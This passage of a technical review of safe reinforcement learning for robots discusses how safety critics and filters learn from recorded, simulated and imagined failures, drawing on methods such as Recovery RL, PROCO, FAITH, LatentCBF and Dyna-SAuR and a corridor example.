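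Switching makes learning harder for the task policy. Suppose it proposes stepping forward from cell 3 in the corridor, and the filter makes the robot step back to cell 2. If the buffer stores what happened, the task policy learns only about stepping back, which it never proposed, and may keep proposing the step forward indefinitely. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the transition. The task policy's buffer records that stepping forward from cell 3 leads to cell 2, as if the filter were part of the corridor, so the task policy learns that the step makes no progress. Without relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task. The critic has its own buffer, which records the step back, because a critic trained on the relabelled transition would learn that walking off the edge is harmless.

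The critic and the recovery policy keep learning from this second buffer while the robot works, so task actions gradually enter their data. In the block task, removing these online updates hurt performance far less than removing the training on demonstrations. Performance was still good with the demonstrations cut from 20,000 transitions to 1,000, and became much worse only below that. If the smaller set kept the same proportion of violations, it contained only about 18 transitions with toppled blocks. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one simulated task in which all the failures look rather alike.

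The main comparison covers six simulated tasks and a physical one, in which a surgical robot had to use camera images to bring its instrument within two millimetres of a target without touching obstacles. Each method's score was its number of successes plus one, divided by its number of violations plus one. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method in simulation and 3 times higher on the robot. Very different records can get similar scores, since ten successes without a violation score 11 and a hundred successes with nine violations score 10.1. SQRL and most of the other losing methods had received the same trained critic, so the comparison is evidence for having a separate recovery policy but provides little evidence about the value of the failure data.

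The violations that still happened give more information about the critic. In the block task, the recovery policy was already in control in at least 95% of them, so the critic had recognised the danger, perhaps too late, and the recovery failed. On the surgical robot, the task policy was in control in every violation, which means that the critic had approved its action. The critic missed these dangers even though more than a tenth of the recorded transitions showed violations. When a moving obstacle was added to the block task, the planning version missed the danger in almost three quarters of its violations.

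Thananjeyan and colleagues, like Srinivasan and colleagues, used low discount factors, between 0.5 and 0.85. They found that when the discount factor was too high, the risk spread so far from the obstacles that the critic could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

### Assuming a competent rescue

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, criticise Recovery RL by comparing it to a learner driver who keeps leaving the road on narrow lanes and may conclude that they are dangerous and avoid them. With an instructor who can grab the wheel in time, the learner could practise on the same lanes. Zhang and colleagues argue that Recovery RL's critic measures the safety of the task policy, which has learned nothing yet when the critic trains on the demonstrations, although Thananjeyan and colleagues define the critic for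 the task policy and the recovery policy in combination. Zhang and colleagues instead take the next action in the critic's target from the recovery policy. Their critic should then score an action as dangerous only if it leads to a dead end, a state from which no policy can avoid failure.

If the critic is exact and the recovery policy is the best possible, this choice cannot raise the estimated risks, so the filter permits every task policy it permitted before and possibly more. In a deterministic environment where failure follows within H steps of entering a dead end, a threshold of γ^H (about 0.35 for γ = 0.9 and H = 10) also keeps the robot out of dead ends. However, a real recovery policy may be worse than the critic's estimates assume, and then an action can have a low risk estimate even though the robot will not recover from it.

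The critic also has to evaluate actions chosen by a recovery policy that is still learning, and the data may not contain those actions. Zhang and colleagues avoid evaluating unrecorded actions by using *expectile regression*. For each state, they fit a value V(s) to the risks of the recorded actions there, penalising overestimates more heavily than underestimates. Suppose the corridor's data contains equal numbers of steps back and steps forward from cell 3, with risks of 0 and 0.9. An ordinary average would give 0.45. If overestimates count nine times as much as underestimates, the best fit is 0.09. The target for stepping forward from cell 2 is then 0.9 × 0.09 ≈ 0.08, which is close to the true value of 0 and doesn't depend on the score of any unrecorded action.

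Zhang and colleagues combined a million transitions from an SAC learner's replay buffer with a million from random actions, which they added because the learner's failures tended to be similar. To focus on the data most relevant to safety, they kept only the 100 transitions before each violation. This makes failures a much larger share of the data, but it may discard near misses, from which the critic could learn that the robot can recover.

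They tested the method on five simulated navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard collection, and ended each run at the first violation. They adjusted the thresholds so that the methods would be about equally safe after training.

| Task | Reward, Recovery RL | Reward, dead-end critic | Test runs with a violation, Recovery RL | Test runs with a violation, dead-end critic | Violations in training, Recovery RL | Violations in training, dead-end critic |
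|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.8% | 2.3% | 311 | 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 | 20.8 | 0% | 1.8% | 92 | 86 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 7.8% | 3.5% | 408 | 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 4.3% | 9.1% | 1,006 | 786 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 22.0% | 4.8% | 546 | 706 |

The gain in reward is large in three of the tasks. The safety results are mixed, because the dead-end critic allowed more violations than Recovery RL after training in two tasks and more during training in a third. The researchers also added each filter to task policies trained without a filter. In this test on DoggoGoal1, a task with a legged robot, Recovery RL's filter gave control to the recovery policy in 99% of the steps, and the reward was close to zero. The dead-end critic's filter intervened in 78% of the steps, and the reward was 13.3.

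The new next action does not account for the whole difference. Zhang and colleagues also introduced expectile regression and stopped updating the critic during the task, which gives the task policy a more stable environment to learn in. When they changed only the way Recovery RL looks ahead, without expectile regression, the filter became less cautious but still intervened often and kept the reward low. They attribute this to the scores of actions missing from the data.

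The recovery policy, however, must be free to choose unrecorded actions. A variant limited to recorded actions was unsafe, because in some states every recorded action leads to failure and an unrecorded one is more likely to avoid it.

The training violations in the table exclude those in the dataset. On PointGoal1, plain SAC caused 12,375 violations during its own training, and half of the dataset's transitions came from a learner of that kind. The count of 236 therefore covers only the violations the robot caused after the dataset had been collected.

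### Datasets with few failures or none

Offline safe reinforcement learning goes further and learns the whole policy from a fixed dataset, without any practice on the task. It usually allows a budget of violations per run. Much of this work uses data from *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which provides more than 75,000 runs from 38 simulated robot and driving tasks. The researchers recorded these runs from policies they had trained under different budgets, so the datasets contain many violations.

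A simple baseline, which trains a policy to imitate only the runs that stayed within the budget, did well on them. The researchers compared it with a policy trained to imitate all the runs. On the Safety Gymnasium tasks, with costs scaled so that the budget is 1, imitating only the safe runs lowered the average cost from 2.30 to 0.60 and the average reward from 0.34 to 0.27. But even this baseline needs labels that identify the unsafe runs, and it produces a policy without a critic, so it can't estimate the risk of an action that another task policy proposes.

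The methods that did learn a critic were unsafe in some tasks and overly cautious in others. CPQ, for example, reached about ten times the permitted cost in two tasks where a car has to press buttons, but in the driving tasks it incurred almost no cost and earned almost no reward. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the cost threshold. A slightly wrong value estimate rarely changes much in ordinary reinforcement learning, but when there is a cost limit, an estimate that is a little too low removes the penalty altogether, and one that is a little too high makes the policy stop acting. Most methods became safer with more data. CPQ deteriorated sharply in some tasks when the researchers relabelled some high-cost runs as low-cost and high-reward, which suggests that a few wrongly labelled failures can do more harm than missing ones.

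These 2023 baselines are no longer the state of the art, but their successors still depend on recorded violations. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) deleted all unsafe data from 17 tasks and retrained six existing methods on the rest. No method stayed within the cost limit on more than three tasks, even though the limit was lenient, allowing about ten violating steps per run. CCAC, which deliberately overestimates costs, had the highest average cost of the six.

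The explanation again involves dead ends. Xue and colleagues describe a person who supervises data collection and stops the robot whenever it is about to hit something. The last recorded state is collision-free, but the robot's momentum would have caused a collision a moment later. Because the dataset contains no collisions, every state in it is labeled "safe", and the labels give a critic no basis for scoring these last states differently from the rest. The policy then passes through them to maximize reward.

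Their remedy, PROCO, adds knowledge from outside the records. A language model is given a description of what counts as unsafe and writes a short program that labels states, using a somewhat stricter standard than the description. In one task, the description forbids coming within 0.3 metres of a hazard. The first program marked 2% of the safe data as unsafe and the second marked 40%, so the procedure had the model revise it until the share was between 10% and 30%. The final program used a distance of 0.45 metres. A learned model of the robot's movements then simulates possible outcomes one step after each recorded state, and those that the program labels unsafe serve as failures for training the critic. The stricter labels compensate for the short simulation because they move the edge of the unsafe region closer to the states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure.

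Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three of the six methods. The table gives averages over the 17 tasks:

| Method | Tasks within the limit, alone | Tasks within the limit, with PROCO | Average cost, alone | Average cost, with PROCO | Average reward, alone | Average reward, with PROCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSPC | 2 | 8 | 6.99 | 1.44 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| CAPS | 1 | 12 | 4.96 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
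| FISOR | 0 | 15 | 10.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Safety improves a great deal, and reward falls by half or more. The original policies earned part of the lost reward by breaking the safety rules. In the velocity tasks, for example, robots earn more reward by exceeding the speed limit. But a filter that forbids too much would also improve safety and lower reward, and these averages don't show how much of the loss comes from each cause.

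In a more informative test, Xue and colleagues compared the critic's safety scores with those of a FISOR critic trained on many real violations. PROCO's critic rarely scored a state as safe when the FISOR critic scored it as unsafe. By this measure it missed almost no dangers, but the FISOR critic is itself learned, so its scores may also be wrong.

PROCO also needs some real failures collected in advance. It uses 100 unsafe transitions per task, very few compared with the usual datasets, to check whether the language model's program recognises all of them. When Xue and colleagues left out the corrections based on such checks, FISOR with PROCO had an average cost of 1.45, above the limit.

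Xue and colleagues also added real violations back to the data, from 10% of the original unsafe data up to all of it. With only a little unsafe data, PROCO remained much safer than FISOR alone, and FISOR's results depended more on which violations were sampled. The choice between them became a matter of preference only with the full set, where PROCO had lower cost and FISOR had higher reward. PROCO's cost rose moderately as violations were added. The researchers suspect that the policy, which partly imitates its dataset, began to imitate the violations too. If they are right, records of failures should be used to train the critic but kept out of the data the policy imitates.

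Recorded failures may be plentiful but unlabelled. A dashcam archive, for example, may contain thousands of dangerous moments that nobody has marked. *SafeMIL* (2025) learns from a small number of runs known to be bad, such as drives through a red light, and a large unlabelled collection of good and bad runs. Nobody has to mark the moment a bad run went wrong, because the method uses multiple-instance learning, in which a label applies to a whole group of examples and the learner infers which of them account for it.

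Other recent work tries to keep the policy close to the recorded actions, so that it rarely needs a safety judgement on unrecorded ones. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) fits a policy to transitions that never visit an unsafe state, and restricts the new policy to actions that the fitted one could take. The fitted policy does not control the robot itself, because it may still give some probability to behaviour that is not in the data. On fifteen of the tasks from Liu and colleagues, *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) instead selects part of the dataset and tries to certify that it is safe. Where it can't, it returns a cautious selection explicitly marked as uncertified.

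*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds an actual filter. It assumes that engineers know which states are unsafe, and uses the dataset to work out which actions are safe with high probability. The filter then restricts the search for a policy that improves on an existing safe one. It helped most when data was scarce, raising both average and worst-case performance. In the corridor, fallback records alone would give no grounds for certifying either the step over the edge or staying at cell 3 as safe.

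## Adding dangerous and task-relevant actions in simulators and learned models

Failures in a simulator, such as a robot spilling sweets, leave nothing to clean up and use only computing time, so engineers can collect as many as the critic needs. They can also return the robot to the moment before an accident and have it try something else, which a recorded dataset never allows. But actions are usually continuous, so engineers can't try all of them in every state and must choose which ones to sample. Simulated failures are also useful only if the simulator behaves like the real robot.

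### Choosing which actions to try

The simplest way to choose actions is at random. In the corridor with cells 0 to 4, a robot that starts in cell 0 and picks back, stay or forward with equal probability takes 30 steps on average to fall into the drop. Over many runs, it tries every action in every cell. But steps back and forward mostly cancel out, so random exploration is slow to reach distant dangers. If the drop is 40 cells from the start instead of four, the average rises to 2,460 steps.

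A high-entropy policy, like the one SQRL trains with, is rewarded both for doing the task and for varying its actions. It reaches task-relevant states much sooner than random actions do, and tries variations on the task actions there. But it fails less often as it improves, so the buffer must keep the early failures for the critic to learn from.

Engineers can also collect data by running the task policy itself. This data covers the actions that a switching filter will have to evaluate, but it contains no failures if the policy is careful, and only the kinds of failure that policy causes if it is reckless.

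The most systematic scheme is a single deviation from the fallback policy. The simulator puts the robot in some state, the robot takes one arbitrary action, and the fallback policy chooses every action after that. In the corridor, twelve such trials give the correct risk for all twelve state-action pairs, which are the risks a switching filter needs. But if the trials started only in cells 0 and 1, the data would again leave out cell 3.

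| Actions in the training runs | What they add | What may stay missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random | All kinds of actions near the starting states | Long purposeful sequences, such as grasping and lifting |
| High-entropy policy | Task states and variations on task actions | Dangers that the policy has learned to avoid |
| Task policy's own | Task states and task actions | Dangers that this policy never meets |
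| One deviation, then fallback | Any chosen action, with the right continuation | States far from the starting states |

### A critic built on the single deviation

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, make the single deviation part of their critic's definition. They score an action by the worst harm that follows if the robot takes it once and then acts as safely as it can:

Q(s,a) = max{h(s), min over a′ of Q(s′,a′)}

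The harm h(s) is positive inside a forbidden region and negative outside it. This makes Q a margin critic with the sign reversed, so high scores mean danger. Training uses a discounted version of the formula. A fallback policy, which the researchers call the backup actor, learns to choose the lowest-scoring action and supplies a′ in the next-action target.

FAITH fills its replay buffer with simulated runs instead of staging the deviations one at a time. These are runs of the task policy with the filter switched on, and some runs in which the fallback policy acts with a certain probability. The buffer is large enough to keep violations and near misses from early training after the task policy has changed.

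The task policy trains only on filtered runs, and its reward includes no penalty for danger. When it proposes a dangerous action, the filter substitutes another, and the task policy learns from the substitute's reward. This teaches it to propose actions that still complete the task after filtering.

The filter is a neural network that corrects the proposed action. Its training loss is the squared size of the correction plus a weight λ times the amount by which the critic's score exceeds the limit. When no action is safe, the same loss steers the robot toward the least harmful one, and a perfectly trained filter would choose an action whose score exceeds the lowest possible score by at most D²/λ, where D is the largest distance between two actions. For a one-dimensional action between −1 and 1 and λ = 100, this bound is 0.04.

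One test uses a point mass on a line, for which the best behaviour can be calculated exactly. The mass must stay within one unit of the centre, although the reward favours moving outward and the mass can brake only weakly. FAITH kept it inside from every start where that was possible. FAITH's return was −220.6, compared with −219.4 for the optimum.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the fallback runs in the buffer with more runs of the filtered task policy. The share of safe runs fell from 100% to an average of 83.9% over three trainings, with a standard deviation of 27.9 points. This is consistent with two trainings staying at 100% and one dropping to about 52%. In a simulated driving task, the same change lowered safety only from 100% to 97.7%. The researchers say safety probably fell because the critic had to score actions outside its data. Task runs therefore cannot replace fallback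 runs, because the next-action target is computed from the fallback policy's actions.

They also kept the critic but replaced the correcting network with a search through 1,025 sampled actions for the closest one that passed. This did not change the point mass's safety, but 3.1% of the driving runs now contained a violation. The wider search may have found more of the critic's mistakes, though the evidence comes from only three training runs. A new task policy trained through the finished filter did about as well as the original, so the filter also works for a policy it was not trained with, at least on the same task.

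The largest test uses a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, which has to keep its whole body out of areas where people might stand. Without a filter, it succeeded in 80.4% of 4,096 walking runs. FAITH raised this to 99.95% while keeping 97% of the unfiltered return. A conventional barrier filter based on a simplified model of the robot came close. One setting matched FAITH's safety with 92% of its return, and another reached 99.71% safety with practically the same return. When the researchers pushed the robot at the start, FAITH was safe in 85.5% of runs and the best conventional setting in 84.5%. FAITH also earned less reward there, because the robot gave up its balance to fall away from the protected area. The physical humanoid has been shown only in demonstrations, without safety statistics, so it is unclear how much of the simulated performance carries over.

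### Practising inside a world model

Good simulators exist for walking robots, but hardly any exist for bags of sweets. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy therefore train their latent safety filter's simulator from recordings. For the bag task, they recorded 1,300 runs of the real robot. In 1,000 runs it moved at random, in 150 it grasped the bag without spilling, and in 150 it picked up the bag and spilled. They labelled the visible spills by hand.

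An existing pretrained vision network turns each pair of camera images into a long list of numbers, the latent state. The world model learns to predict the next latent state from the last three and the robot's action. The researchers then freeze the world model and train a margin critic and a fallback policy on imagined runs, which can include any number of spills even though the data contains only 150 real ones. Every run starts from a recorded image, because an arbitrary list of numbers might not correspond to any real scene. The runs are also short, 25 steps in their car experiment, so that prediction errors have less time to build up.

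When the robot is working, the filter uses the world model again to predict the state the proposed action leads to, then checks the critic's value at that state. The critic then only has to estimate how well the fallback policy can do from there, while the filter relies on the world model to predict the consequences of unusual actions correctly.

Nakamura and colleagues first tested this on a simulated car that has to avoid a round obstacle, where a numerical method gives the correct answer for every state. The world model learned from 2,000 runs with random steering. The resulting critic wrongly scored 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe, compared with 1.1% and 0.8% for a critic given the car's exact position. Of 250 starting states from which the car could avoid the obstacle, the fallback policy succeeded from 240, compared with 246 when exact positions were available. Images were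 therefore enough in this test, where the data covered the actions well.

In a harder simulated task, a robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. The task policy alone toppled a red block in 36% of 50 trials. The latent safety filter reduced this to 20%, and the robot lifted the green block in all the other trials. The researchers also trained a risk critic like SQRL's in the same world model. At a threshold of 0.1, it allowed violations in 28% of trials and left 4% unfinished; at 0.05, the figures were 22% and 70%. Each critic learned from the behaviour of its own cautious policy, so the comparison is more informative about risk and margin critics than about coverage.

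For the real bag, Nakamura and colleagues deliberately trained a bad task policy on demonstrations of lifting a bag from its closed end, with the opening sealed so that nothing fell out. With an open bag, this policy spilled Skittles in eleven of fifteen runs without the filter and four with it. In three of those four, only one Skittle fell out. A good task policy lost one Skittle in one run with the filter and one run without it.

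### What imagined runs cannot add

The number of imagined runs is unlimited, but the information in them is not. For any action, the critic's error obeys

|Q_critic − Q_real| ≤ |Q_critic − Q_model| + |Q_model − Q_real|

where Q_model is the correct score inside the world model. More imagined runs can shrink the first term on the right, but they leave the second untouched.

Suppose a world model learns the corridor from fallback records alone. Those records contain no step forward from cell 3, so the model might predict that the robot stays where it is. Ten thousand imagined steps forward would then all end safely. A critic that scores the step as 0 would fit them perfectly, so the first term would be 0 while the second was 0.9. The step would also appear well covered, because the imagined data contains it ten thousand times. To detect the problem, engineers have to measure coverage in the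 real records used to train the model.

A gap in the model's data can also make the filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues retrained the car's world model on data without right turns. The critic then scored a state as unsafe whenever only a right turn would have avoided the obstacle. These were false alarms, because the car could still turn right. In the corridor, the data leaves out the action that causes the accident, so the filter can miss the danger.

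The filter, trained only on red Skittles bags, still prevented spills with green and purple ones and on a black tablecloth. But it made the more dangerous kind of error with M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, and the robot spilled the contents of two of the three varieties. In one case the filter intervened before the spill but could not prevent it. The researchers suspect that the vision network recognised the similarity between the bags, while the world model could predict only how a Skittles bag moves. They acknowledge that the filter can protect only against outcomes its world model can predict, which is why the recordings had to include spills. A later method, UNISafe, makes the filter avoid predictions the model is uncertain about.

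### Mixing fallback and task actions

LatentCBF, the second bag-robot filter, uses its critic to judge task actions directly. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues found that the usual training procedure doesn't prepare the critic for this, because the replay buffer fills with actions the current fallback policy takes in the world model. The buffer contains hardly any data on dragging the bag along the table, although this may be an action the filter should allow.

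To fix this, they fill the buffer with imagined runs, each with an equal chance of following the task policy or the fallback policy. Each run starts from a random recorded image and lasts eight steps. The task policy plans sixteen movements from a single image, so the computer can execute the first eight without generating new images for the policy.

The buffer also stores the next action a′, which comes from the same policy as a. The target therefore never uses the score of an action missing from the buffer. However, a task action's score now depends on what the task policy does next, whereas the theory assumes the safest possible next action. This can cause false alarms, as with the reckless runs in the corridor. The bag robot's task policy had learned from both safe and unsafe grasps, so this may well have made the critic more cautious, but the researchers didn't test the alternative.

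Mixing also leaves out some of the actions that the filter searches. The filter considers 7,600 candidates in 19 sets of 400. Most of them lie on lines that start at the task or fallback policy's action, and these lines often change only one direction of movement. The buffer mainly covers the ends of these lines, so the critic has to interpolate between those ends.

### Smoothing the distance to failure

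The other change concerns l, the distance to failure that a classifier learns from yes-or-no labels. To discourage steep changes in l, LatentCBF picks a safe latent state and a failed one during training, chooses a random point on the line between them, and adds a penalty if the slope of l there differs from a small target value. These intermediate points need no labels. Other terms in the loss raise l at safe states, lower it at failed ones, and keep its sign correct.

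Nakamura and colleagues prove that a smooth l can make the critic's state values smooth too. If l changes by at most K per unit of distance between states, the state value changes by at most

K × max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL)}

L limits how far one step can drive two nearby states apart, and γL must be below 1. At γ = 0.9, the second factor is about 1.8 for L = 1.05 and 10 for L = 1.1. For the bag robot, γ was 0.995, so L would have to be below about 1.005. Two nearly identical states could easily violate this limit if the gripper just catches the bag in one and just misses it in the other. The researchers say that the bound may be weak when objects touch and that its assumptions may not hold in a latent space. The theorem therefore explains why smoothing might help but does not guarantee that it will.

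They compared the filters on a simulated car that has to pass two round obstacles using images of its surroundings. The correction in the table is the average change to the turn rate, which ranges from −2 to 2, over the steps where the filter intervened.

| Filter | Smoothed l | Average correction | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 41% |
| Switching | no | 1.5 | 97% |
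| Nearest passing action | no | 1.3 | 97% |
| Switching | yes | 2.0 | 100% |
| Nearest passing action | yes | 1.1 | 100% |

The researchers report that LatentCBF corrected the car 45% less than switching did. This figure compares the last two rows, and part of the difference comes from smoothing, which made the switch intervene more strongly. The reduction is 27% compared with the unsmoothed switch. The corrections also varied widely, with standard deviations of about 1.

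Smoothing also had a small effect on the classifier. The share of all states that were failures but were classified as safe rose from 0.63% to 1.0%, while the share of false alarms fell from 2.5% to 0.6%. The drop in collisions therefore did not come from detecting more of the failures themselves.

### Where the bag robot's gains came from

On the real robot, Nakamura and colleagues ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the task policy spilled in every trial from the first position, in none from the second, and in 85% from the third. In the table, a stall is a trial in which nothing spilled but the robot did not lift the bag.

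| Filter | Smoothed l | Spills | Stalls | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching | yes | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Nearest passing action | no | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Nearest passing action (LatentCBF) | yes | 0% | 20% | 80% |

LatentCBF succeeded in 48 of the 60 trials (80%) and switching in 23 (38%). With switching, the trials that would have spilled stalled instead. Without smoothing l, searching for the nearest passing action did no better, so the improvement required both the smoothing and the different filter.

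LatentCBF stalled in 60% of trials at the third position and in none at the others. Besides the filter's own coverage problem, its corrections sometimes moved the robot into situations that the task policy's demonstrations had not covered, and the task policy then could not finish the lift.

This comparison doesn't measure the effect of mixing, because no row leaves it out. The switching filter used the same critic as LatentCBF. The evidence for mixing comes from a separate test, in which the robot already held the closed end of the bag and attempted a fixed diagonal lift. Without a filter, this lift always caused a spill. The researchers trained a second critic with smoothing but without task runs and used it in the same kind of filter. With that critic, the robot moved erratically and spilled in 20% of trials, more often than with LatentCBF.

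With ten runs per method, 20% means two spills. Even if LatentCBF had none, this would be weak evidence that mixing helps. If mixing made no difference and two of the twenty runs ended in a spill anyway, both would fall in the group without mixing about 24% of the time. The erratic movements support the researchers' explanation, and so does FAITH's experiment, in which removing the fallback runs instead of the task runs also reduced safety. But the size of the effect on the real robot is unknown.

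Mixing also makes the critic somewhat less general. LatentCBF assumes that the task policy already exists and stays fixed while the critic trains. The first latent safety filter used the same critic for a person steering the robot by hand and for two task policies. A critic trained on one task policy's actions may need retraining when another policy proposes very different ones.

### When generated labels are false

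Engineers can also change the training data by generating new transitions or by altering the labels or frequencies of old ones. This *data augmentation* takes little effort, but it can train the critic on events that never happened.

When a world model generates a transition, both the next state and its failure label are predictions. The label can be wrong because the world model predicts the wrong state or because the classifier misjudges a predicted state that looks unlike its training images. Either error might occur when a gripper pulls a stiff M&M's bag.

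Relabelling keeps a transition but changes its label. For example, engineers could mark the last ten steps before every spill as unsafe, so that the critic learns to expect spills early. If the robot could still have saved the sweets five steps before the spill, some of these labels would be false alarms. If the spill had become unavoidable fifteen steps before it happened, the first five of those fifteen steps would keep a false "safe" label. The right cut-off also depends on the fallback policy, since a better policy can still prevent the spill at a later step.

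Oversampling repeats the steps before failures, which are rare but informative. Every label is true, but the altered frequencies may bias the critic. Suppose an action leads to failure 5% of the time. If engineers keep all the runs that failed but only one in ten of those that didn't, failures make up about 34% of that action's records. A risk critic trained on them would greatly overestimate the danger unless the training corrected for the selection. This bias doesn't arise in a deterministic environment, because the same action in the same state always has the same result.

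Interpolation creates points between safe and failed states. If an engineer labelled the midpoint as half dangerous, the label could easily be wrong. Cell 2 is halfway between cell 0 and the drop, but the robot can walk away from there. The midpoint between the latent states of a full bag and a spilled one may not correspond to any physical scene. LatentCBF avoids such labels by penalising only the slope. It still assumes that danger increases steadily along the line, so a learned distance of 0.3 does not mean that the sweets are any particular distance from falling out.

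### Counting uncertain predictions as failures

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these techniques in a method called Dyna-SAuR. The method trains seven networks to predict the robot's next state. Their predictions tend to diverge where training data is missing, so the size of the disagreement measures epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing data and not from randomness in the environment. Dyna-SAuR treats a prediction as trustworthy only if this uncertainty is below a threshold. An imagined run that leaves the trustworthy region counts as a failure, even if the robot would have been safe outside it.

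The method works in rounds:

1. The seven networks train on all the real data so far.
2. The filter trains entirely on imagined runs.
3. The task policy trains on real and imagined data with the filter switched on, and its real transitions join the data for the next round.

As the data grows, the trustworthy region expands and the filter can become less strict. In the corridor, fallback records would leave the outcomes of both stepping into the drop and staying at cell 3 uncertain, so Dyna-SAuR would forbid both at first. Staying is safe, but Dyna-SAuR would keep forbidding it until the robot's data made the predictions near the edge certain enough.

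Dyna-SAuR's critic does not score individual actions. The filter makes a straight cut through the space of actions and passes everything on one side of it, and the critic scores the cut. If the action is a push between −1 and 1, a cut might allow only pushes of at least 0.3 to the right. The filter earns 1 for every step within the safe and trustworthy region and −1/(1 − γ) for leaving it. A run that lasts T steps therefore has the value

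(1 − 2γ^T)/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99, the value ranges from −100 for immediate failure to 100 for a run that never fails, and a value of 0 corresponds to failure after 69 steps. A small penalty on strict cutoffs keeps the filter from blocking more actions than necessary.

Half of the imagined runs use the task policy with added noise, and half use noise alone. The noise changes gradually from step to step so that random movements do not immediately cancel out. Many runs start shortly before an earlier failure, 10 to 50 steps before it in a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart and 20 to 100 steps before it for a simulated two-legged walker. Starting closer might leave the filter no way to prevent the failure. The model generates a new outcome from each starting state, so oversampling these states does not distort outcome frequencies as copying old failures would. When Eisele and colleagues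 used ordinary starting states instead, failures increased in both tasks. This experiment also removed the extra starts from high-reward runs, so it does not isolate the benefit of starting near failures.

Treating uncertainty as failure protects the critic only if the networks' predictions differ where they are wrong. To check this on the cart, Eisele and colleagues compared the predictions of five successive models with the true next states on a grid of positions, angles and speeds. Every prediction inside the trustworthy region had an error below 0.01. Many accurate predictions lay outside it, so the generated labels erred toward false alarms. The check covered only two slices through the cart's four-dimensional state space, with the other two values held at zero. The walker's state space has 17 dimensions, and networks trained on the same data can make the same mistakes.

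The cart had to carry its pole to a goal near the end of the track, and it failed at most once in each of ten training runs. In both tasks, Dyna-SAuR caused at least a hundred times fewer failures than any of the three methods compared with it. Among the safe methods, it earned the most reward on the cart and about as much as the best on the walker, but a method without any safety mechanism earned more in both tasks.

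But these counts leave out the data that Dyna-SAuR starts with, 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. Eisele and colleagues recorded it without any safety constraint, using a controller that kept the robot upright, adding noise, and replacing every second action with a random one. The other methods also had this many steps before the counting began, so the comparison is fair, but the total number of failures is higher than the results suggest. The walker needed far more data because a single cutoff can let through a wide range of movements in six dimensions, and the model has to be accurate for all of them. Even then, its trustworthy region grew less clearly than the cart's, and its reward stopped improving. The researchers consider expanding this region in high-dimensional tasks a limitation of the method.

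## Exploring where failures are costly

A filter that protects a robot while it learns also determines which actions enter the data. The robot never tries the actions the filter blocks, so the data can't show which of them were safe. Dangers the filter misses do appear in the data, but only through the accidents they cause.

### Why false alarms persist

Suppose the critic in the corridor gives the step forward from cell 1 a risk of 0.6, when its true risk is 0 and the filter's threshold is 0.5. Whenever the task policy proposes this step, the fallback policy moves the robot back to cell 0 instead. The replay buffer records only the step back, however often the task policy proposes the step forward. The robot also never reaches cells 2 and 3, so this one wrong score keeps all six actions there out of the data, including the one that earns the reward.

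If the critic instead gives the step into the drop a risk of 0.2, the filter lets the robot fall. The target for that step is then 0.9, and training corrects the score. Missed dangers along the robot's route are therefore corrected after they cause accidents, while false alarms remain. The failure rate does not reveal these false alarms, because a robot that moves back and forth between cells 0 and 1 never fails.

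If the critic is a neural network, updates on recorded actions also change its scores for blocked ones. This might happen to remove a false alarm, but it might also remove a correct one. Recovery RL keeps training its critic during the task, but only on actions the robot executes, so it has the same problem.

Engineers could occasionally let the robot try a blocked action. This would safely correct the false alarm in cell 1 but cause a fall in cell 3. The critic might give both steps the same score, so the engineers need other information to decide which blocked actions are worth trying.

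### Expanding a known safe set

One approach starts from a set of states in which the fallback policy is known to work. The robot tries a new action only if the fallback policy could still recover from every plausible outcome. Observing the actual outcome narrows the range of plausible outcomes for similar actions, so the robot can then try some of those too.

Using records from inside the safe set to judge states outside it requires an assumption about how fast danger can change from one state to the next. Without that assumption, the records would be compatible with anything outside the set. SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm for tuning a machine's parameters without unsafe trials, uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that estimates an unknown function from nearby measurements and gives a mean and a standard deviation at every point. SafeOpt assumes that the function is smooth enough that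 its true value stays, with high probability, within a chosen number of standard deviations of the mean. The original version also needs a limit on the function's slope.

In the corridor, the unknown function is the clearance, the number of steps to the drop, which must stay above 0. Suppose the robot measures the clearance of its current cell to within 0.2, and the engineers assume that clearance changes by at most 1.5 from one cell to the next. They also know that the fallback policy can step back from any cell with positive clearance.

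In cell 1, the clearance is at least 2.8. The clearance in cell 2 must then be at least 2.8 − 1.5 = 1.3, so the robot may step forward, which removes the false alarm. It may not enter cell 3 yet, because the clearance there could be as low as 2.8 − 3 = −0.2. Once the robot has measured at least 1.8 in cell 2, the lower limit for cell 3 rises to 0.3, and the robot may enter it. In cell 3, it measures at least 0.8, so the lower limit for the next cell is −0.7. The robot therefore never takes that last step, and it has reached the reward without falling.

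The result depends on the assumed slope. At 2 per cell, the robot would never enter cell 3, because even a perfect measurement in cell 2 would leave cell 3's lower limit at 0. At 0.5 per cell, the lower limit for the drop would be 0.3, so the robot would walk off the edge. The rule about stepping back is equally important, because if cell 3 sloped toward the drop, its clearance would still be 1 but the robot could not return from it. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) addressed this by modeling the system's movements with a Gaussian process, which made it possible to also check whether the system would return to a stable state.

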